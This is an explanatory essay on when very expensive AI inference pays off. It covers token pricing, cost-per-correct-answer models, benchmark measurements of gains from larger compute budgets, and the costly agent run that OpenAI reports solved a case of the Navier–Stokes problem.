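# Which tasks are valuable enough to justify the most expensive AI inference

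## What a costly AI query buys and when it pays

An AI company pays once to train a model, which sets the model's internal numbers. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, and it costs money each time someone asks a question. The cost is usually a matter of cents. But models often do better on hard problems when they can use more computing power during inference, and some users and AI companies now spend thousands of dollars, in a few cases millions, on one answer. Such peak-capability spending means paying for far more computation than ordinary use needs, in order to get the best result the model can reach. It would be wasted on most questions. Whether it makes sense depends on how much the answer is worth, how fast the chance of getting it grows with the budget, and how hard it is to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

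AI providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a word fragment, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest general-use model of the AI company Anthropic, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, pairing new, record-high benchmarks* (2026). At that price, a dollar buys 25,000 output tokens, or about fifty pages of text. A million dollars buys 25 billion, more than anyone will ever read. Nearly all of them are intermediate work, so the buyer needs a way to find the answer among them.

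PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains why a model's output costs more than its input. A model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass, but it writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the entire model from memory again for each token. Hard problems require a lot of output, so many of the largest bills are mostly for output.

### Three ways to spend more on one problem

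Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. The simplest way to increase it is to let the model reason for longer, so that it can write out intermediate steps, try an approach and go back when it notices a mistake. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) points out that users pay for these intermediate tokens even when the provider hides them. Long reasoning also takes time, because the model works through one step after another, and a model that starts with a bad idea may stick with it.

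Another way is to run the same problem many times. A model's output is partly random, so separate attempts take different routes. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 2%, fifty attempts give a 64% chance and 150 attempts give 95%. The attempts can run in parallel, but a person or a program then has to pick out the right one.

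The money can also pay for a team of agents. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as code execution and search. One agent may split up the problem, others work on the parts, and others check the results for errors. Unlike separate attempts, the agents can build on each other's partial results. But they also spend tokens reading each other's messages, and one agent's early mistake can spread to the rest. Large projects usually combine all of these methods.

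A higher price can also buy speed without any further thinking. Franzen reports that Anthropic's fast mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price.

### What the customer pays and what the company pays

The customer price is what a user would pay for the tokens, and the compute cost is what the AI company spends to produce them. Published accounts of expensive results often give only one of these figures, and the two can differ several-fold.

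Outsiders can't accurately measure the gap between the price of tokens and the cost of serving them. When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026, it didn't report how many tokens it sells or its revenue and cost per token. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticised this omission. The research firm Sacra puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. That spending covers more than serving customers, so the ratio for serving alone is presumably higher, by an unknown amount. If the 85% margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* applied to serving tokens, the computing behind a $1,000 bill would cost $150.

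Even the compute cost varies with demand for the chips. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its near-term cost is fixed. A long research run on idle chips therefore costs very little extra. When customers want every chip, the same run displaces sales, and its cost is close to the customer price. The cost may be higher still if the company has to rent more capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at rates well above those of its long-term contracts.

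An AI company can justify attempting some problems that its customers can't, which is one reason to expect the most expensive uses of a model to happen inside the company that made it.

### When another attempt is worth its price

Take the case of repeated attempts. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and there is a verifier, meaning a procedure that tells whether a proposed answer is right, which costs nothing to run. The user tries until an attempt passes. On average that takes 1/p attempts, so one correct answer costs c/p. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, gave the quantity that name. If the answer is worth V to the person paying, trying pays when

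V > c/p.

If each attempt costs $50 and has a 2% chance of success, the cost-of-pass, or expected cost of one success, is $2,500. If the model can never succeed, the cost-of-pass is infinite, no matter how cheap the tokens are.

Checking is seldom free. If it costs k per attempt, the condition becomes V > (c + k)/p. Suppose an expert has to read each of those $50 attempts and charges $500 each time. The cost of a correct answer rises from $2,500 to $27,500, most of it for the expert, so cheaper tokens would hardly help. A program that did the expert's job would cut the cost by a factor of eleven.

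A check's reliability matters as much as its price, especially when correct answers are rare. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, about 20 out of 1,000 will be correct. A check that accepts one in fifty wrong answers will pass about 20 wrong ones along with the correct ones, so about half of the accepted answers will be wrong.

A model that costs more per token can cost less per correct answer if the problem is hard enough. Erol and colleagues applied their measure to models released up to early 2025, always allowing a human expert as the fallback. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for American school students, the expected cost per correct answer was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small and very cheap model, and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost more per token but reasoned at length before answering. On two-digit addition, the small model was cheaper, at $0.00005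 per correct answer compared with about $0.001.

The same study found that two popular ways of spending more rarely repaid their cost. In majority voting, the model answers many times and the most common answer is used. In self-refinement, the model criticises and rewrites its own work. Ten votes cost ten times as much as one answer, so the cost-of-pass falls only if the success rate rises more than tenfold, which is impossible if the model was already right more than a tenth of the time. Cost-of-pass is a fair measure if a wrong answer costs nothing beyond the price of a retry. It is a poor one if the user has only one attempt at a high-stakes task, because raising the success rate from 60% to 80% may then be worth far more than the extra tokens cost.

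The rule's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent, since they all come from the same model and share its blind spots. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be within the model's reach, with a 4% chance of success per attempt, or out of its reach altogether. The first attempt again has a 2% chance of success, and the cost-of-pass looks like $2,500. After fifty failures, though, the probability that the problem is within reach has dropped from one half to about 11%. The next attempt has less than a 0.5% chance of success, and at those odds a correct answer costs almost $11,000. Someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds may never stop, so a sensible budget includes a point at which to give up.

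### How much to spend in all

Longer reasoning and teams of agents don't come in identical attempts, so it is more natural to ask how the chance of success depends on the total budget. A model's success plotted against the money it may spend is its capability curve. A common rough shape is a straight line on a logarithmic scale: each tenfold rise in spending x adds a fixed amount b to the probability of success, p(x) = a + b·log10(x). The net value of spending x is then

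V·p(x) − x.

The last dollar should bring in exactly one dollar of expected value. Differentiating gives V·b/(x·ln 10) = 1, so the best budget is

x = bV/ln 10,

where ln 10 is about 2.3. Let b be 0.1, so that each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points. For an answer worth $1,000 the best budget is about $43, and for an answer worth $1 million it is about $43,000. The budget grows in proportion to the value, at 4.3% of it.

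The larger figure, $43,000, can be checked against budgets ten times smaller and ten times larger. With a million dollars at stake, going from $4,300 to $43,000 costs about $39,000 and adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, which are worth $100,000. Going to $430,000 would add another ten points, also worth $100,000, but would cost about $390,000 more. If $43 gives a 20% chance of success, a budget a thousand times larger gives only 50%. Nobody would pay that much for thirty points to save an afternoon's work, but they are worth $300,000 when a million dollars is at stake.

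The same calculation applies to a company that runs its own model, but its computing costs less. If it pays a fifth of the customer price for compute, its best budget in dollars stays the same but buys five times as much computation, which adds another seven percentage points at b = 0.1.

The formula holds only where the straight line gives a probability between 0 and 1. Spending at the peak is also better than spending nothing only if the chance of success there exceeds b/ln 10, here 4.3%. This condition matters on very hard problems. Suppose the model has no chance below some threshold budget and gains ten percentage points for each tenfold increase above it. With a threshold of $10,000 and an answer worth $1 million, spending $43,000 gives a 6.4% chance of success and an expected profit of about $20,000. With a threshold of $20,000, the same spending gives a 3.4% chance and an expected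 loss of about $10,000, so the best budget is zero.

Real curves also flatten. Once the model has tried every approach it can generate, further spending only produces repetition, and b falls towards zero. This point varies by task and model, and has to be measured.

These considerations favor tasks with four features. The answer should be worth a lot. Ideally, it can also be reused many times. For example, a change that saves one cent each time a program runs is worth $1 million over 100 million runs. There should be a cheap and reliable verifier, because otherwise the cost of checking or the harm from false answers outweighs everything else. And the capability curve should still be rising at the budget in question. Mathematics, software security, drug design and forecasting differ a great deal on these counts. V is the value to whoever pays, which can be far below the value to the world,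 as when a proof that is very valuable to mathematics earns its finder nothing.

### Whether long tasks are becoming too expensive

If the cost of the hardest work AI can do were rising faster than the value of that work, spending on peak capability would lead only to impressive demonstrations that few people could afford to repeat. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that something like this might be happening. The research organisation METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that an agent completes half of the time. This horizon had been growing exponentially for years, and Ord asked how the cost per hour of human work replaced had changed.

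Ord worked from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. The line for a human software engineer is nearly straight, at $120 an hour at best, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. AI agents start out much cheaper and their hourly cost falls to a minimum, but their curves then flatten as more spending stops extending their time horizon. The lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near the ends of the curves, hourly costs were often 10 to 100 times higher. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task not quite three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its limit of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, and failed half of the time.

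Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, that heavy spending explained part of METR's trend, and that practical use would fall further behind the trend over time.

The essay acknowledges that its data are thin. It covers only a handful of models and doesn't plot hourly cost against release date. The prices for OpenAI's models, which account for much of the upward slope, were estimates based on an older and more expensive model. Dividing the spending on METR's chart by the horizon also overstates what a typical task costs, because the chart shows the maximum spending allowed per task and many tasks finish well below it.

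*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a reply from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons a bill can grow. The model may be doing a bigger job, which would also have taken a person longer, or it may be using more computation relative to what a person would have cost on the same job. Only the second reduces the advantage over human labour. A model that handles a two-day task for twice the price of a one-day task has become more useful and no less economical. Redwood therefore proposes plotting performance against cost as a fraction of human cost. It expects that, with better models, cost will stay proportional to task size up to larger tasks before returns fall off.

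Redwood's yardstick is the right one, at least where the AI would replace a person who could do the job. But Redwood offers no measurements. Its charts use made-up data, and it says it only suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. It also allows for exceptions that bear directly on expensive inference. It thinks AI systems' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did owe much to using far more computation relative to human cost. And in fields where answers are easy to check, it expects a long stretch of poor but real returns, where, for example, eight times the computation lets a model do a task twice as long. At that rate, the cost relative to a human rises with the square of the task's length, so a model that starts at 1% of the human cost would cost as much as the human on tasks ten times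 as long.

Beyond parity with a hired expert, the expert's price is still a useful comparison if the expert could do the work. If experts have tried and failed to solve a problem, there is no human price to compare, and the most it makes sense to spend is the value of the answer. Ord compares peak AI performance that costs too much for ordinary use to Formula 1 racing. For anyone with a problem worth $1 million, $43,000 for that performance may be a good price.

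### Why sellers may supply too much

All of this assumes that the buyer decides how much computation to use. Often the provider decides, and it earns more when the model uses more. Artola Velasco and colleagues model the market as a game in which each provider picks a level of test-time compute and users choose the provider that offers the best value, meaning quality minus price.

Their opening example has two providers, each charging 25% above cost. The first can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of 25 cents, or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. The second can answer with 50% accuracy at a cost of 50 cents, or with 95% accuracy at a cost of $10. A user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents. The first provider's cheap answer is therefore worth $1.40 to the user and sells for 31 cents, a gain of $1.09. Its costly answer is worth $1.80 and sells for $1.25, a gain of 55 cents.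 Both gains are larger than any the second provider offers, so the user stays with the first either way. The provider picks the costly answer because it raises profit from 6 cents to 25, even though it reduces the user's gain by 54 cents.

Competition doesn't remove the problem, because it only forces the leading provider to stay ahead of the next best offer. In experiments with open models on mathematics, science and question-answering benchmarks, the researchers found the market up to 19% inefficient, comparing the total benefit to users and providers with the best attainable. Those were small models on ordinary questions, so the figure can't be carried over to million-dollar runs, but the incentive to use extra tokens still applies wherever the seller bills by the token and controls the effort. It disappears when an AI company spends its own computing power on its own problem, and it reverses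 under a flat monthly fee, where every extra token costs the seller money.

As a remedy, the researchers propose an auction. Providers bid a price and an expected quality, and the user's payment depends on how much more value the winner offers than the runner-up. The researchers prove that this leads to the socially best amount of computation. The auction requires providers to know their average quality on the kind of question being asked, which is reasonable for medical coding or school mathematics. For a single open research problem, providers have no such average to bid, so the buyer has to judge from the model's record on other problems whether the next tenfold increase in computation is likely to help.

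## Measuring which tasks improve with a larger budget

To measure b, the number of percentage points that each tenfold rise in spending adds to the chance of success, researchers have to run models at many budgets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, did this in 2026.

### Seven benchmarks at rising budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a program or another model can mark. TerminalBench covers command-line jobs for agents, SWE-Bench Pro covers changes to real software, FrontierMath covers expert-level mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam covers expert questions from many disciplines. In HealthBench, a model marks replies in medical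 conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. The paper also includes earlier results, partly from other models, on 71 hacking exercises and one simulated attack on a company network.

The models attempted each task on the five main benchmarks ten times, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Because an agent's history soon exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, the model summarized its earlier work whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens and continued from the summary, a technique called context compaction. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, they were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half, only that it had been received. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

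An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. This standard is generous where the model had no feedback, because a real user would still have to decide which answer to use. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, but the findings about larger budgets still held.

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared success at the largest budget other evaluators typically allow with success at their own limit. The two budgets are much further apart on some benchmarks than on others, so the last column below gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

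| Benchmark | Typical budget and tested limit, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

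TerminalBench scores look almost flat, but the budget grew by barely a third. All six models were still improving at the limit, though a slope measured over so small an increase is only a rough guide. The FrontierMath figure comes from twelve problems and has a margin of plus or minus 11 points. HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, with every model levelling off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

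AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, gives figures that look larger. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam. The software figure starts from a lower budget than the table, so it includes gains that other evaluators already capture. The percentages also appear to be relative. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained only 11.9 points over a wider range of budgets, so 22% can't mean 22 points. It could mean a rise from 34% to about 42%, the average score at the limit.

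On the hacking exercises, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the average attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. These budgets include both the tokens an agent reads and those it writes, and an agent rereads much of its history at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens, account for most of the cost of coding agents.

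### Smooth averages and sudden successes

AISI found that each doubling of the budget on hacking tasks raised the success rate, averaged over many tasks, by about the same number of percentage points, as the formula for the best budget assumes. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* looked at tasks one at a time and found that successful attempts at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. An agent with a budget well below that number almost never succeeds, and extra tokens add little when the budget is already well above it. The average rises smoothly because the number of tokens needed differs from task to task.

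*EdgeBench* (2026) shows the same contrast on 134 tasks. Progress on single tasks included long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and even reversals, yet the average for each of the six task families followed a smooth S-shaped curve. The formula is therefore more useful to someone with a hundred problems than to someone with one. A person with a single problem doesn't know how large a budget it needs, and may spend a lot of money before seeing any progress.

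Thresholds also make many short attempts a poor substitute for one long attempt. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, nearly all of ten 5-million-token attempts will run out of tokens before finishing. McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten shorter attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 3 on FrontierMath, where the three newest models did worse than with a single long attempt.

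Long attempts also have limits. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the chess Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Someone who makes ten times as many independent attempts as a rival has ten-to-one odds of producing the best one, so independent attempts gain 400 points with every tenfold increase in their number. The agents improved throughout, but eventually by no more than 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. From then on, spending the money on a new attempt is at least as good as continuing the old one.

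### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens that tasks require with the time a skilled person would need. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking exercises, the institute took the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had succeeded. It grew roughly as a power of human time:

tokens ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0.

At α = 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens, and at α = 0.7 it needs five times as many. As tasks got longer, the token bill would then stay a constant fraction of a person's wages or become a smaller one. Redwood Research suspected this, and it is more encouraging than Ord's evidence. However, counting only the cheapest success leaves out failed attempts, so it gives a minimum cost rather than what a user should expect to pay. Individual tasks also scatter widely around the trend.

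AISI also gives round numbers that don't match this result: thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. At α = 1, an hour-long task should take 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task, but AISI's numbers rise by a factor of about a thousand. That would need an α of about 1.7, at which a task ten times as long takes fifty times the tokens. Even going from 10,000 tokens to 1 million implies an α of 1.1. AISI described the fit as forthcoming work and didn't explain the difference.

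The simulated network attack is a partial check on α. It would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If one hour of work takes at least a million tokens, an α of 1.7 implies that 20 hours takes about 160 million or more. An α near 1 implies at least 20 million, which is much closer to the observed result. The fitted exponent is therefore more believable than the one implied by the round numbers, at least for tasks that take a person up to a few days.

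Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first and makes models look less capable than they are. AISI measured this effect with the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time (METR usually uses 50%). For the best models on the hacking exercises, it rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Models could therefore complete tasks about seven times as long with 20 times the budget. In Redwood's scenario of poor but real returns, where eight times the computation doubles the task length, the tasks would have been less than three times as long. Task length still grew less than proportionally to the budget, which is consistent with METR's (2026) view that agents' gains from extra spending level off sooner than people's.

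### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, extends the measurements to projects that take several weeks. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new version must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, bioinformatics tools and cryptographic software. Epoch AI allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest.

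The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved one task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI estimate that a person would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer, that work would have cost between $9,600 and about $82,000, so the model cost 0.3% to 2.6% as much. This attempt succeeded, but many others failed. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with a score of 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The 19-day run cost $2,600, whereas software benchmarks often allow between $1 and $10 per task. For its current leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

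The original programs are open-source, so the models had probably seen their code during training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on others they did seem to have memorized. Memorization may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the successes. A bigger difference from ordinary software work is that the original program fully specifies what the new one should do, while few customers can describe what they want that precisely.

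### When longer thinking adds nothing

Users who want better answers usually start with the setting that controls how long a model reasons before it replies. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested this setting on 11 models, using 820 new problems that combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. One is a river-crossing puzzle with weight limits that rule out the textbook solution.

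Ability was measured in logits, a scale based on odds. Six models gained between 0.6 and 0.9 logits when they went from low to high effort, about as much as the difference between two leading models. A gain of 0.6 raises a 50% chance of solving a problem to roughly 65%. GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 when it went from high effort to the top setting. That would raise a 50% chance to 50.3%, and it is well within the margin of error. Even the strongest model got full marks on only 39% of the problems, so the benchmark was hard enough to show a larger gain.

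This is consistent with the gains on hacking and FrontierMath, because the amounts of computation are so different. Each test of a model at one setting used about 56 million tokens for 4,100 answers, or about 14,000 per answer. AISI's agents could use several hundred to several thousand times as many tokens on one task, and they could run programs and correct their mistakes. GPT 5.4 Pro's result shows only that its top setting was poor value for single replies to problems of this kind.

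### Does it matter whether an agent can check its work?

According to AISI, the tasks differ because more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Steep gains on tasks the agent has no way to check would be evidence against this explanation, as would flat results on tasks it can check well.

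Much of the evidence is consistent with larger budgets helping more when models can tell whether their answers are right. On FrontierMath, where models could run code, telling them whether their answers were right raised their gain only from 11.4 points to 11.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools, it raised the gain from 8.3 points to 15.5. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets helped agents on hacking exercises, where finding a hidden piece of text proves success, but not when they had to investigate an attack from the defender's side.

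The 8.3 points without tools or a verdict are harder to explain. A model can check a derivation by working through it again, and in GIM the step from medium to high effort helped about twice as much with logic as with general knowledge. But if rethinking counts as checking, it becomes difficult to refute the explanation that larger budgets help when models can check their work. *Proof of Time* (2026) is a clearer counterexample. Its agents judged scientific ideas using only evidence from before the outcomes were known, so they couldn't test their verdicts. Most models still became much more accurate with a limit of 50 messages instead of 15, apparently because they gathered more evidence.

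Feedback doesn't always make a larger budget useful. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents could run their code and still gained only about one point per tenfold increase in budget. On HealthBench, showing models their score after every reply raised their gain beyond the usual budget from 0.1 points to just 0.5, so missing feedback can't fully explain the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack medical knowledge, that the marking model may fail to recognise better replies, or that the test setup suits the task badly. However, splitting the budget among ten separate attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one reply at or above the median score from 50% to 78%, which could have helped someone able to pick out the best reply.

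The only way to measure the effect of a larger budget is to run the same agent on the same tasks with a higher limit. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of repairing faults in running computer systems, the agents that used the most tokens weren't the most successful, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found no link between higher token use and success in coding. These findings provide little evidence about larger budgets, because agents use more tokens when they are stuck and differ in how many they typically use.

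A broader version of the explanation fits better. More computation helps as long as further steps keep bringing in information the model can use, such as a failed test or a relevant document. Forecasting, where nobody can check an answer until the event, will be a hard case for either version.

### From benchmark points to money

A gain on a benchmark doesn't measure economic value. Benchmarks usually give an easy task the same weight as a week's work. Their designers also provide the grading, so the results leave out what a buyer would pay to check an answer and what a wrong answer would cost. And if the answer to a problem is already known, solving it again has no economic value.

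A buyer who knows what an answer is worth can use these slopes to set a budget. For an answer worth $1,000, the formula gives a best budget of about $51 using the slope for FrontierMath, $27 for Humanity's Last Exam and 50 cents for HealthBench, assuming each HealthBench point represents an equal share of the answer's value. A medical answer would have to be worth about a hundred times as much as a mathematical one to justify the same spending.

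Extrapolating these slopes to the largest budgets is less certain. A million dollars is almost 400 times the cost of the 19-day MirrorCode run, and more than 16,000 times the cost of any attempt at AISI's hacking exercises in the March results. Newer models may also have different curves, since AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports success on a harder simulated network than the one in the budget experiment.

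## The Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis proofs

In September 2026, OpenAI spent several million dollars' worth of computing on mathematics and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody has published the cost of that proof. No buyer would have paid what either proof cost to produce.

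### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and engineers and forecasters use them to model aircraft, blood flow and the weather. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, with no molecules, so the speed of a flow that starts out smooth could grow without limit at some point within a finite time. This is called a singularity, or blowup. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against blowup by evening out differences in speed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalized sense, but he couldn't show that those solutions stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question of whether they always do one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

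The official Navier–Stokes problem can be solved in any of four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Versions C and D require one example of a breakdown in infinite space (C) or periodic space (D), and an outside force may act on the fluid. That force must also be smooth, since otherwise an infinitely strong force could produce infinite speed.

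OpenAI's agents proved C and D with an example in which a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. Near the singularity, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous, but they have to cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. The proof relies on this outside force, so it doesn't settle A and B, which don't allow one.

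### From a hundred agents to ten thousand

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard a rumor on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had a new internal model, still in training, that was doing unusually well at mathematics, and they ran it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The model ran as groups of agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.

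Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some had to prove that the flow stays smooth and others that it can break down, so the researchers didn't have to guess which was true. They also set some easier problems, including the blowup question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler question for about 50 hours and, to the researchers' surprise, found a singularity that needs no outside force.

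The Euler result made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising of the big problems. The researchers moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution into their prompts. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. At first they encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received these insights found the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's public model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

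The run doesn't show how much team size mattered. The number of agents, the model and the prompts all changed within four days, and OpenAI hasn't reported trying the same problem with a smaller team. A thousand agents with access to the Euler solution might also have succeeded, or they might have stalled. Navier–Stokes therefore gives only one point on the capability curve, which isn't enough to estimate the curve's slope.

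### The bill

The agents wrote about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The internal model had no public price, but the programmer Willison (2026) calculated that the whole effort would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens. The Navier–Stokes share would have been $6.5 million.

OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck gave a lower estimate of the computing cost, several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. It isn't clear whether he meant Navier–Stokes alone or all the attempts. If "several" means three to five, the company's cost was between about half and three quarters of the customer price for Navier–Stokes alone, or between a fifth and a third of the customer price for all the attempts.

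The customer figures also leave out the tokens that the agents read. If input made up most of the cost, as it does for coding agents, a customer would have paid more than $13 million for the Navier–Stokes work. Input's share was probably smaller here, because these agents wrote about 48,000 tokens per message they sent and so seem to have spent most of their effort on their own reasoning.

The 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million tokens, or $650, each. AISI allowed single agents budgets of that order in its hacking exercises, although its limits also counted input tokens. The bill was large because there were so many agents. Running them in parallel mainly saved time, since their 88 hours of work added up to 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one agent a century.

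OpenAI gave no token count for the Euler proof, but agent-hours give a rough estimate of its cost. The Euler group used about 5,000 agent-hours. The large group used 880,000 if it ran at full size from the start, or 380,000 if it ran only for the 38 hours left after a 50-hour Euler run. At the same cost per agent-hour, the Euler proof would have cost a customer about $37,000 to $86,000, around 1% of the price of the larger result.

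Spending that 1% changed the odds of success for the rest. An attempt that costs $6.5 million and has a 2% chance of success makes sense only if the answer is worth more than $325 million. If success on a related problem raises the chance to 20%, an answer worth $33 million is enough. These percentages are invented, but any buyer could copy the order of spending by paying for an attempt at the easier problem first and committing the large budget only if that attempt succeeds.

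The cost of a success should include the failed attempts, so $15 million is the fairer price for what OpenAI set out to do. The failures are weak evidence about whether the agents could have solved the other Millennium problems, because the researchers took agents off those problems after a few days.

### How much of the proof already existed

The agents completed an approach that two Spanish mathematicians had been developing for years. Most specialists studied these equations with computer simulations, after Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used one in 2013 to find a blowup for a fluid inside a cylinder. In his 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead used methods that need no computer. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, built solutions out of infinitely many layers. Each layer is a well-behaved flow driven by a smooth force, but their combination contains a singularity.

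By 2023 the pair had used this method to prove a blowup for a version of the Euler equations. But the sum of infinitely many smooth forces isn't always smooth, and theirs wasn't, so the method didn't meet the Millennium problem's conditions. The remaining step was to build a cascade of layers whose total force stays smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on this work, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

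The $6.5 million therefore paid for the last step. Nobody has counted the salaries and years that went into the earlier steps, and without that work the same budget might have produced no proof. A company choosing where to spend would do well to look for problems that experts have already brought this close to a solution.

### Why spend more than the prize

The $1 million prize can't explain the spending. If each tenfold increase in spending raised the chance of success by ten percentage points, the prize would justify a budget of only about $43,000. Even if the agents had solved all six open Millennium problems, the prizes would have totaled $6 million, less than the customer price of $15 million. The money would also have come late, because the Clay Institute, according to TVP World, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI said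 it didn't intend to claim the prize.

The theorem also has no obvious commercial use. Real fluids consist of molecules, so a singularity in the idealized equations doesn't affect how an aircraft flies. The theorem is valuable because mathematicians learn from it, but they don't pay OpenAI for that knowledge.

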